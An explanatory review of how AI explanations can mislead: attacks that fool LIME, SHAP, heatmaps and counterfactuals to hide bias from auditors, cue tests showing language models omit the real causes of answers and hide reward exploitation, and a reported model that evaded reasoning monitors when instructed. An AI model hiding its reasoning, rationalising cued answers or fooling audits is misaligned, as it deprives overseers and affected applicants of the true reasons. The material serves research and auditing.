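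The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, had no adequate evidence that its product worked with "zero gender or racial bias", and the company settled. The claim fits the broad definition of fairwashing because it could give buyers a false impression of fairness. But it was a marketing claim about results, not an explanation of how the software made decisions.

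The lack of documented cases has at least two possible causes. If a forged explanation succeeded, applicants would see no reason to complain, so courts and regulators might never hear of it. Companies may also have little need to forge one, because they seldom publish rules that summarise a whole model. A US lender would find it simpler to leave an embarrassing factor out of a short list of true reasons than to train a surrogate model.

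## Altering feature scores and heatmaps without changing the decisions

Researchers have made standard explanation software, such as LIME and SHAP, produce feature scores and heatmaps of their own choosing while the model's decisions stayed the same, or nearly the same. An attacker can do this by altering the input, the model or the sample of cases that the explanation method uses. An auditor can therefore be misled even if she runs the software herself instead of relying on surrogate rules written by a bank. Some heatmaps contain little information about the model even when nobody has tampered with anything.

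### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two tests of whether a heatmap reflects what a neural network has learned. The network's weights store what it learns in training. In the first test, the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the heatmap at each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a heatmap that explained its decisions should change drastically.

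In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the new labels. On new images, this network did no better than guessing. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan related to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of an image using gradients from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its heatmap of a bird hardly changed as the weights became random. Two other methods gave mixed results. The outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores, which show whether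 a pixel counted for or against the prediction, were soon unrelated to the original ones.

Those two methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the shapes in the image appear in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model, and its output looked much like the heatmaps that failed. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, although any picture of a bird would produce that outline.

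*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the first test depend on the images. It uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients. A photograph with only one object may leave little else to highlight. Researchers still use the original test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check a new type of heatmap. But a method that passes the test can still be easy to manipulate.

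### Altering the input

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell, and chose in advance which heatmap each image would produce. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat. Their algorithm searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

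Here x is the original image, h is the heatmap, hᵗ is the heatmap the attacker wants, and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. γ sets the weight of the second term. The algorithm starts from the original image and makes a few thousand small adjustments, each of which lowers the total.

The researchers attacked six explanation methods, using 100 randomly chosen images for each. The altered images produced heatmaps close to the targets without ever changing the network's classification. Results were similar for three other networks.

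The attack works because the network's decision surface is sharply curved. Images that receive the same output form a surface, much as points at the same height on a hill form a contour line. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up the hill is perpendicular to the contour. The more sharply the contour bends, the more the steepest direction changes with each step along it. An attacker can likewise move an image along a sharply curved surface, keeping the output constant, until the gradient matches the target heatmap.

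Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can go. For a smooth network and a gradient heatmap scaled to length 1,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀)

where p and p₀ are two images on the surface, d is the distance between them along it, and λ is the sharpest curvature nearby. A more strongly curved surface allows a bigger change. The distance along a winding surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that look alike can have very different heatmaps.

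### Altering the model

An attacker who alters the model can change its explanations for every input at once. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) gave trained image classifiers further training that penalised wrong classifications, as usual, but also any heatmap that differed from a target the researchers had chosen. In one version, the target heatmap highlighted the border of the picture, whatever the picture showed.

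The test used 10,000 images that the altered networks had not been trained on. The attack on Grad-CAM met the study's threshold for success on 89.2%, 97.3% and 81.8% of the images for three networks, and the networks' accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. A harder attack was meant to swap the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture. It succeeded about 95% of the time for one combination of network and explanation method, but almost never for the newest network.

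The extra training might have changed which parts of the picture the network relied on, in which case the new heatmaps could have been right. Heo and colleagues checked this for one network by changing pixels in order of their supposed importance. Following the original heatmap's order disrupted the altered network's predictions about as much as it had the original network's. Following the new heatmap's order disrupted them less than a random order did. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same pixels, and its new heatmap was wrong. That heatmap was made with Grad-CAM, a method that had passed the tests with random weights.

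In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) used further training to make a sensitive feature look unimportant in explanations of a model. They penalised the model whenever a small change in that feature affected its training error. In US census data, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before this training and for practically nobody afterwards. For LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29. Although the penalty used only gradients, it lowered gender's importance under all six explanation methods they tried.

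These explanations were less clearly false. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to gender, so the low scores may be partly correct. But the model can still treat women worse through features that correlate with gender. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that does not use age but rejects the only deserving young applicant and accepts both deserving older ones. An explanation that gives age a score of zero is faithful to that model, but a user would be wrong to read the score as proof of fairness. In their experiments, the extra training increased unfairness on some measures and datasets and reduced it on others.

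Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how a bank could mislead people about a model that still uses gender directly. The bank's model computes

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a comparable scale. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for everyone, the bank can add 1,000 times that amount without changing anybody's score:

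score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × tax

For a woman whose income is 1 on this scale, gender contributes −0.9, income 400.1 and tax −400, so the total is −0.8, the same as before. An explanation that multiplies each feature by its weight now makes the decision look almost entirely financial, which hides the role of gender. But an auditor who can test the model directly can still detect the bank's use of gender, because changing "woman" to "man" in the file and leaving the rest alone raises the score from −0.8 to 1.0 under either formula.

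Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Training determines what a model does with real data but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely open, and gradients depend heavily on that behaviour. If real data vary in d of D possible directions, an attacker can build a model that gives the same outputs as the original on all real data, but whose gradient heatmap differs from any chosen target by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once the maps are suitably scaled. For images, d/D is very small. In experiments, they made classifiers produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2%.

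### Treating the explanation method's queries differently

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered records, many of which describe people who could not exist. When LIME adds random noise to the numbers, for example, a defendant with two earlier convictions may become one with 2.7. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate against real people but give harmless answers for these artificial records.

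The attacker starts with a sample of real files and makes altered copies in the way LIME or SHAP would. She trains a second classifier, the detector, to tell the copies from the originals. Then she combines two models into one:

- If the detector classes a file as real, the biased model f decides.
- If it classes the file as artificial, a harmless model ψ decides.

Real people therefore get the decisions of f, while the explanation mostly describes ψ.

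In the test on the COMPAS data from Florida, f predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The researchers added a made-up feature unrelated to race, and ψ used only that feature. Before the attack, LIME's explanation for one defendant gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the made-up feature zero. After the attack, race had zero and the made-up feature had 0.42. Race still decided the defendant's outcome, but an auditor reading the second explanation would not have seen that.

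The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the ranking when tested on people whose files the attacker had not trained on. The last column shows how often the combined model in the SHAP attack gave the same decision as f.

| Data and sensitive feature | LIME, one decoy feature | SHAP, one decoy feature | SHAP, two decoy features | Same decision as f (SHAP attack) |
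|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit, gender | 91% | 85% | Not reported | 80% |

The attack on LIME worked as the paper claims. It changed none of the decisions, and race appeared in second or third place only about as often as any other feature. The attack on SHAP was weaker. Slack and colleagues write in their introduction that neither method flagged the sensitive features as important for any test case, but with two decoys, SHAP still ranked race first for a third of the COMPAS defendants. The attack also changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions, probably because the detector misclassified some real people as artificial.

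SHAP resists the attack partly because its scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and its average output. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several features, including race. Each biased model in the experiments used only the sensitive feature, which few real models would do, so the experiments do not show how well the attack would hide a smaller bias.

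Counterfactual explanations are open to a related attack. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes neural networks deliberately trained so that common methods of finding counterfactuals give misleading results. These include the method proposed by Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, which offers several counterfactuals at once. The methods are vulnerable because a small change to a person's file can produce a drastically different counterfactual. Suppose a bank's software reports that an applicant needs another £15,000 of income to get a loan, but would have reported only £2,000 if a minor entry in her file had been slightly different. The advice may be true, in that the extra £15,000 would get her the loan, but it still misleads her if the software's search missed a much easier route.

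### Choosing the people SHAP compares

A company can also manipulate SHAP without changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical audit. The auditor knows the model's output for every man and woman in the company's data and finds that women do worse. The company replies that the gap comes from acceptable features, such as occupation. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. This requires people's full files, and for privacy reasons she agrees to accept a sample of only a few from each group.

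The company gives the auditor an honest sample of women but selects the men. For each man, it calculates the score SHAP would give gender if it compared the women with him alone. It then gives more weight to men who make that score small, while keeping the spread of the model's outputs close to the spread for all the men. The auditor uses two statistical tests to compare the outputs of her sample with the full list of outputs, and finds nothing suspicious. She can run SHAP herself and get the same scores the company reported.

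As a simplified example, suppose gender gets −20 points in comparisons with half the men and −2 points in comparisons with the other half, and the model's outputs are similar for both halves. With a random sample of the men, gender's average score is −11. If 90% of the sample comes from the second half, the average is −3.8. The overall gap stays about the same, so SHAP assigns the missing points to other features.

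In experiments on four datasets, the attack reduced the score of the sensitive feature by up to 90% without being detected. In one example from the census data, gender had the most negative score before the attack and ranked sixth after it. The attack depends on gender mattering more in some comparisons than in others. If a model subtracted a fixed number of points for being a woman, comparing a woman with any man would give gender the same score, so the company would gain nothing by choosing which men to use.

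### Who could carry out each attack

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Altered image (Dombrowski and colleagues) | The model's gradients and control of the image |
| Further training (Heo and colleagues; Dimanov and colleagues) | Control of the model and training data |
| Model changed away from real data (Anders and colleagues) | Control of the model, and knowledge of how the features depend on each other |
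| Different answers for artificial queries (Slack and colleagues) | Control of the software that returns decisions, a sample of real files, and knowledge of how the explanation method makes its queries |
| Manipulated counterfactuals | Control of training and knowledge of the counterfactual method |
| Selected comparison group (Laberge and colleagues) | The right to choose the auditor's sample |

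The company that runs the model could carry out every attack in the table, and it has the clearest motive because it has decisions to defend. A loan applicant could control the scan of her payslip, but she would rarely have the model's gradients, and she would gain little from changing the explanation if her loan was still refused. Attacking the model requires skilled staff and leaves traces in code or training records. The company could instead select a favourable sample, which requires no new model or software and which it could pass off as a routine choice.

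Some attacks depend more than others on the attacker knowing which explanation method an auditor will use. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor would therefore make this attack harder by keeping the choice of method secret. Secrecy would help less against the retraining attack by Dimanov and colleagues, which worked on six methods at once.

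### Defences and their limits

Smoothing makes a heatmap depend less on sharp bends in the decision surface. Dombrowski and colleagues calculate the heatmap from a version of the network in which smooth curves replace the kinks in its internal functions. This largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images. It also resisted attacks aimed at the smoothing itself, although these still had some success. A similar defence, SmoothGrad, averages the heatmaps of typically 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, which takes correspondingly more computing. Heo and colleagues could fool SmoothGrad convincingly only by giving up about 10% of the network's top-five accuracy, compared with about 1% in their main attacks. A regulator who measured accuracy would probably notice a loss of that size. However, a heatmap calculated from a smoothed network describes a slightly different model from the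 one that made the decision.

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of an explanation that concerns directions in which real data never vary. In the loan example, this gives both versions of the model the same weights, about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, so the role of gender is visible again. It also gives tax some weight in the original model, which did not use tax. If two features always move together, the method cannot show which of them the model uses. The method also requires working out how real data vary, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small images.

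Realistic sampling is the most direct defence against Slack and colleagues' attack, since a detector cannot pick out queries that look like real files. *Don't Lie to Me* (2023) cites several papers on better sampling, including one by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja on "dieselgate-like deception", a reference to Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. Slack and colleagues varied the quality of the detector, measured by its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The attack on LIME worked well only above about 0.8, but SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45. With a poor enough detector, both methods ranked race first. These results suggest that better sampling could defeat the attack on LIME fairly easily, while SHAP would need queries that are much harder to tell from real files. Realistic queries also have the same limitation as Anders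 and colleagues' method, because they never separate features that always occur together.

An auditor can also combine several explanations, which forces an attacker to fool all of them. Slack and colleagues' experiments support this approach because their attacks affected LIME and SHAP differently. But it offers less protection against attacks that work on several methods at once. Heo and colleagues found, for example, that training a network to fool one heatmap method often distorted the heatmaps of others.

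*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack on LIME and SHAP and uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results for comparison. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that explanations can change with the way a model measures the similarity between cases, even when performance is similar, and recommends that developers report that choice. Reporting it would help readers, but it would not stop a dishonest developer from choosing the measure that gave the most convenient explanation.

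The technical repairs to heatmaps and queries do not fix a biased comparison group, because in that attack SHAP works correctly on the files it receives. The auditor would have to draw the sample herself from the company's full records. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the company keeps those records private, so she would need the power to demand them.

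## Whether language models report their real reasons

The attacks on feature scores and heatmaps require someone to tamper with the system, but a language model can misstate its reasons without any tampering. Suppose a loan officer gives a language model an application and adds, "I'm inclined to refuse this one." The model recommends refusal and cites the applicant's income, although it would have recommended approval without the officer's remark. The applicant can argue about her income, but she won't learn from the explanation that the remark changed the recommendation.

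### The cue test

Researchers plant remarks like this on purpose to find out how often a model's written reasons mention them. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue favours.
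4. Count how often the written reasons in those cases mention the cue.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switched cases that mention the cue / all switched cases

Suppose the model switches to the cued answer on 100 of 400 questions, and its reasoning text mentions the cue in 25 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 25%. In the other 75 cases, the reasoning text leaves out the cue even though it changed the answer. The researchers exclude the remaining 300 questions because nothing shows that the cue affected the answers.

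Some of the 100 switches may have happened by chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. If 10 of them did, and none of those 10 texts mentioned the cue, the true rate would be 25 out of 90, or 28%. Researchers can reduce this error by turning off the randomness in how the model picks its words.

The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues reproduce two of its cues. The first reordered the options in a set of example questions so that the right answer was always (A). The second was a user's remark that they thought the answer was (A) but were curious to hear the model's view. One question was whether it is plausible that LeBron James, a basketball player, took a corner kick.

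According to Barez and colleagues, such cues reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the reordering and argued in detail for the wrong answers. Because the fall in accuracy shows only how strongly the cues influenced the answers, later researchers made the disclosure rate, or how often explanations mention the cue, their main measure.

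### How often models mention the cue

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning text that omitted the cue tended to be longer than text that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

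Young used the same six kinds of cue on twelve models whose weights are public. The models answered 498 exam questions, with and without cues, and switched to the cued answer 10,276 times. The table gives results for six of them. For the first column of figures, Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other two columns come from a cruder search for keywords such as "professor".

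| Model | Reasoning discloses the cue (judge) | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| All twelve models | 69.7% | 87.5% | 28.6% |

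DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that models became more open within a year. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model.

The measured disclosure rate depends on the counting method, even when the texts are identical. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases gives a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the unclear cases raises it to 82.6%, while a single judge gives 69.7%.

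The professor cue explains much of the disagreement. The phrase search and panel counted 97.3% of those cases as disclosures, but the single judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, counted 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and then justify the same answer as if it had reached that answer independently. The mention still warns an attentive reader, but the explanation understates the professor's influence.

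Disclosure also depended on the kind of cue. It ranged from 35.5%, when the model was told it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, to 79.4%, when the cue was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. A loan officer's remark is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so these figures give little reason to expect the model to disclose the officer's influence.

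Many users see only the final answer, which mentions a misleading cue far less often than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) sorted 10,506 responses that had followed such a cue. About 55% mentioned the cue only in the reasoning, 32% in both the reasoning and the answer, 12% in neither, and less than 1% only in the answer.

These figures are rough. The keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear by chance in a long text. The prompt also included an instruction to select one answer, so a reply that gave only a letter would count as an omission. But a user who saw only the answer would have found no mention of the cue in about two-thirds of cases.

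### Reasons written before and after the answer

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it uses that text as input when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can affect the result. A justification that the user requests afterwards cannot have affected the answer, and at best it reconstructs what happened.

Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's reconstruction of its reasoning with its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of look-up, using internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

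The reasons a model writes before its answer may still not be its real ones. In one example, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that arrived at 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. Analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it led to 4.

A model that gives sound arguments but doesn't mention the professor has omitted a cause of its answer, whereas the trigonometry model invented one by making up a calculation to fit its answer. An invented step can be easier to catch, since anyone who knows trigonometry can check it. But if the loan applicant's income really is low, checking her file will reveal no error in the paragraph about it.

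Readers can spot some errors without access to the model. Barez and colleagues describe reasoning that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct value, 13, without acknowledging the change. The final answer is right, but it does not follow from the written steps. They consider such text partly useful, and call text "actively misleading" only when it rationalises an answer prompted by a cue. They regard leaving out a look-up as a loss of detail, although the omission would mislead someone who asked how the model did the sum.

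### Whether an unmentioned cue proves anything

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an account can be faithful without mentioning the cue, partly because many accounts that failed the cue test passed one of two other tests. The first replaced all the reasoning with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. The second trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed when it responded without written reasoning.

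Passing either test shows that the reasoning, or the knowledge behind it, mattered to the answer, but the text may still leave out part of the cause. The officer's remark might lead the model to search the file for faults and then recommend refusal because of the faults it writes down. Deleting the paragraph about income would change the recommendation, so the text would pass the first test, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the model looked for faults. Zaman and Srivastava themselves find that a cue can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions the cue.

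The researchers also asked models for many explanations of the same answer. If models left out the cue because they had to compress a complicated process into a short text, some of the explanations should mention it. One small model mentioned the professor cue at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions, while two others did so for less than 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in tags or marked by black squares.

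If each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, 16 explanations have about a 90% chance of including at least one that does. But the applicant gets a single letter from the bank, so her chance of reading about the cue is still 13%.

Barez and colleagues accept that the cue test can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They want an explanation to include the relevant causes of an answer, and a cue that changes the answer is surely one of them, since the two versions of the question differ only in the cue. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody has planted a shortcut and the model may have to work out the answer.

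### When the model settles its answer before the text does

Another approach compares the reasoning text with the model's internal state as it writes. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS in *Reasoning Theater*, using three methods. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. They asked another language model whether the text so far had reached an answer. If the first two methods could predict the final answer well before the third found one in the text, the model was writing as though undecided when its answer was already settled.

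This happened often on exam questions that mainly require recall. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader of the text improved at nearly the same pace for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two narrowed on these harder questions but did not close. Backtracking and statements of sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the model's likely answer.

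Boppana and colleagues' results support Korbak and colleagues' view that reasoning text is more informative when a task is too hard to solve without it. If a model needs the written steps to solve the task, replacing them with a made-up explanation risks a wrong answer.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) compared when nine models internally committed to the correct answer with when their written reasoning stated it, using seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they estimated the probability that the model's internal state gave to the correct answer, treated the model as committed once this passed 30%, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Internal commitment and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. For example, if a model committed at step 3 of 10 but the text first stated the answer at step 8, the two would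 disagree on steps 3 to 7, and agreement would be 50%.

Of roughly 168,000 classified mismatches, 58.0% came after the internal signal had stabilised but before the written deliberation ended. Much of this text seems not to have contributed to the answer, since replacing it left accuracy almost unchanged. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps also gave results 7.8 percentage points better than cutting it off at a random step.

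These results concern when the model settled on an answer, not why. Reasoning written after that point isn't necessarily false, just as a mathematician who sees an answer at once can still write a correct proof of it. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it reveals little about how a model settles on a wrong one, which is when a user most needs the real reasons.

Li and colleagues' findings only partly fit Korbak and colleagues' view. On the same graduate-level science questions that Boppana and colleagues used, agreement was fairly high for every model (69.5% to 81.2%). But across all tasks, reasoning text tended to improve accuracy most where agreement was lowest. One set of planning problems accounts for much of that pattern, so it may not hold elsewhere.

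A model's stated reasoning on a hard question can still mislead readers if the model has a shortcut. Wang and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues among those who found less faithful reasoning on harder questions. That finding is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' results, because a model that can't solve a problem has more use for a cue that supplies the answer.

### Why the written reasons differ from the real ones

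Training is one likely reason that models don't mention the cues they use. A reasoning model rewarded mainly for correct answers earns the same reward whether or not it mentions a cue that supplied the answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit cues for reward, the models disclosed this in their reasoning text less than 2% of the time.

Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of. Herrewijnen and colleagues link the plausibility of models' explanations to this pressure to be coherent, helpful and agreeable. Few people would rate highly an honest explanation such as "I recommended refusal because you seemed to want it." Young suggests that models may learn to keep the cue in their reasoning, where it helps them, but omit it from the final answer, where it could look suspicious. He did not test this hypothesis by training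 models differently.

Rewarding models for correct answers doesn't always make them disclose less. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models trained this way are more faithful than ordinary language models, and Young adds that in Chen and colleagues' experiments the training improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. Some researchers find larger models more faithful and others find them less so, while Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness in the twelve models he tested.

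Models also learn from human writing what a reason looks like. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data must have included many explanations of how to carry the one, but no descriptions of its own internal look-up. So when asked how it added two numbers, it could easily give the usual human explanation. Similarly, a model that has read thousands of refusal letters will have seen low income cited far more often than a colleague's remark.

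A third cause is computation that never appears in the text. The look-up in the addition example happened entirely inside the model, as did the early commitment that Boppana and Li and their colleagues measured. Korbak and colleagues warned that new designs could make more of this possible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. This weakens the argument that a long chain of reasoning has to appear in writing. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

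### What OpenAI reports about its own model

Developers who use reasoning text to watch for misconduct care about monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect from the text what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase from the model's technical documentation, "a substantial decrease".

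A company has little reason to exaggerate this kind of weakness in a product it is launching, so the direction of the change is credible. The change's importance for ordinary users is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid its monitors, which it sometimes did. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

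OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' results on recall questions.

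## Whether users notice empty, random or mismatched explanations

Empty explanations should be easier to catch than a language model's omissions, since readers need only the text to spot them. To test whether people do notice, researchers have shown them explanations that are empty, random or written for a different case, and compared the effect with that of a proper explanation or none. If readers respond to such an explanation as they would to a proper one, its form is probably affecting them more than its content.

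### A request at a photocopier

The method goes back to a field experiment on how much attention people pay to ordinary requests. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters approach 120 people at a photocopier in New York and ask to use it first. The experimenters gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. Silicon Canals, an online publication, gives these rates of agreement:

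| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small request, but only the real reason helped with a large one. Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to, such as being asked for a large favour. If people treat AI explanations the same way, an empty one might reassure someone about a film recommendation but not about a refused loan.

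The experiment, though famous, was small. A post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pools the small and large requests and gets agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. Only 40 people heard each version, so each rate has a standard error of about 8 points, and the 12.5-point gap between no reason and an empty one could easily be chance.

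The comparison between 60% and 93% involves even fewer people. The published percentages fit groups of 15, in which 9 people agreed when given no reason and 14 agreed when given the empty one. If the empty reason made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) repeated part of the experiment and extended it in four studies, three of them at photocopiers. In the first study, with 82 people, whether people complied depended on the information in the request, which suggests that they took in at least some of what they heard.

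### Empty reasons from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the small request to an app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds, ten in each of three groups, used a prototype nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although she disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if this would not affect the result too much.

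One group saw no explanations, and the second saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw fuller explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was. The researchers had simulated the recommendations, so even the fuller explanations described an algorithm that did not exist.

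Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine agreed after empty explanations, and all ten after fuller ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with fuller ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

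Even with groups of ten, the study can show that an empty explanation can raise stated trust, because a difference between two and nine people out of ten is unlikely to be chance. The groups are too small to show that empty and fuller explanations work equally well, since the study could miss a considerable difference. Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. The choice of salad is weaker evidence than the trust ratings, because a split of zero and four could well be luck.

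The empty explanations also contained more than an empty reason. In one, users read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the promise of the best result was relevant to a mother who would eat salad if avoiding it meant giving up too much. The four people who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for her. Three others found the information insufficient to justify ignoring her tastes, so some users noticed how little the app had explained.

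In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert found no such effect among 37 adolescents using Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. Twelve saw a real explanation, which compared the exercise with their own level, estimated how many attempts they would need and charted how many their peers had needed. Another twelve saw only that the website recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated", and thirteen saw no explanation. All of them solved five exercises and then filled in a questionnaire.

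The empty explanation did not differ significantly from no explanation on any measure of trust, and the group that saw it gave the site the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Real explanations raised trust above the level with empty explanations or none when Ooge and colleagues combined several aspects of trust into one score, but not when they asked a single question about it. With only 12 or 13 adolescents per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the empty explanation. Still, the adolescents responded to the real explanation's content, although one admitted not really reading it.

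Two larger experiments measured both what people learned and how satisfied they were. In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to about 100 online workers. When a worker chose a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, and another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group got an "actionable" explanation, one they could apply later, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All the workers then solved new puzzles without help.

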